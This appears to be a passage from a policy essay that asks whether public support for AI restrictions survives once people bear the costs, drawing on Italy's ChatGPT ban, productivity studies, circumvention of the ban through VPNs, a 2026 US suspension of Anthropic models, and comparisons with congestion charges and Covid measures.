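An early analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that the chance that an Italian programmer affiliated with an organisation would publish a new version of some software on a given day fell from about 2.4% to 1.2% in the first two working days, then recovered. The paper described this as a fall of about 50% in output, which made the loss look large, but its broader measures of output didn't clearly change.

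Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and three other countries over four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no clear overall change in output, although Italians became about a third less likely to resolve a reported problem on a given day. Less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them.

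*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole of the ban. When the Italian programmers lost access, their productivity fell by 6.4% and they took up new programming languages 8.4% less. Inexperienced programmers lost the most productivity, the opposite of what the shorter study suggests. Software takes weeks to plan, write and test, so the longer study is probably the better guide to the losses the ban caused.

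Many Italians also looked for a way round the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on an index with a maximum of 100. The rise faded over the next three days. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret these increases as a sign that people looked for and found ways to get back to ChatGPT.

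None of this shows whether Italians supported the ban. Some of the people who searched for a VPN may have thought the regulator was right about privacy. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code. People have since built AI into much more of their work, so the same ban would probably disrupt it more today.

### Models withheld in 2026

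On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that officials worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's limits on tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality.

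The suspension was a weak test of whether people accept losing an AI tool for the sake of security, because the loss was small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic moved new sessions to the customer's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) ("The US orders Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its best AI models"). Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software had more work to do, because their requests to it stopped working. Neither account reports whether customers thought the suspension was justified.

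The order's terms could have caused resentment even among people who took the danger seriously. The order singled out foreigners, and Anthropic said it had received no detailed written evidence for the government's concern. Britain's AI minister noted that the suspension affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A government that reacts this way might build up its own AI industry, which could make an international slowdown harder to agree on.

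In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had decided to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The public had never had the model, so the decision took nothing away from them. This report does not cover public reaction to the decision, but even broad approval would be weak evidence that people accept losing something they already have.

### Does support collapse, or do people adapt?

Opponents of a slowdown could argue that support will collapse once people feel the costs themselves. Supporters could reply that people complain before a rule takes effect and adapt afterward, and both sides can find cases that fit their view.

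| Case | Could people see the benefit? | When would it end? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's carbon taxes | No, they never took effect | No fixed date | A lead in the 2018 poll became a defeat |
| Stockholm's charge | Yes, during the trial | After seven months, then a vote | Support rose |
| Covid-19 distancing | Hardly | Nobody knew | Adherence fell, then fell more slowly |
| Covid-19 masks | Hardly | Nobody knew | Adherence rose |
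| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Hardly | When the regulator was satisfied | Many looked for a way round it |

Stockholm is a counterexample to the claim that support always collapses once the cost becomes personal, because support rose there. Washington fits the claim less well than it seems, because its voters had only heard about the cost. Distancing fits it best, although the evidence is about behaviour rather than support. Together, the cases suggest that support is most likely to collapse when the burden is heavy and ongoing and people can't see the benefit. Support can also collapse before anyone bears the burden, if a campaign makes the burden vivid while the benefit is still only a promise.

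People adapt most readily when the burden is light, as with masks, when they soon see a benefit, as in Stockholm, or when they have a good substitute and so lose little. But they can also adapt by evading a rule, as many Italians did, and people haven't accepted a constraint if it survives only because they can evade it. A ban on using a model is easier to evade in this way than a ban on training one, because a VPN can't give anyone access to a model that was never trained, though it could still give them access to a foreign one.

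Even a successful AI constraint would find it harder to keep public support, because its main benefit is a catastrophe that doesn't happen. Stockholm's residents could see that the streets were emptier even if they distrusted the politicians who had broken a promise. People living under an AI pause would have to take somebody's word that it had made them safer, so trust would matter more. That trust can easily be missing, as it was among Washington's voters, who doubted that they would get their money back. Published inspection results or a fall in the number of break-ins by AI agents might help, but neither would be as convincing as emptier streets.

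A fixed end date is also harder to offer for an AI pause than for a congestion charge. The trial in Stockholm let people see what happened when the charge stopped, and the worst result was a traffic jam. Ending an AI pause to see what happens could cause irreversible harm if the danger is real. A law could instead set a date for a vote on whether to continue the pause. This would give opponents a reason to tolerate it until then, but also a date to campaign towards.

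The burden of a long pause could also grow, whereas drivers in Stockholm paid the same charge in July as in January. Suppose foreign companies keep improving their AI tools during a national pause, and each month their newest tool would save Ruth, the bookkeeper, another quarter of an hour a week compared with hers. After two months she would be losing half an hour a week, which she may not notice. After two years she would be losing six hours a week that her competitors abroad save. If every country paused, there would be no newer tool for her to miss out on. A national pause might therefore become unpopular quickly, even if most people would tolerate a global one for years.

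Researchers may soon get a better test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count because it came after the release. Researchers could recruit regular users now and ask what they would accept, then question them again a week and six months after the next model is withdrawn, and check whether those who still approve have stopped using it.
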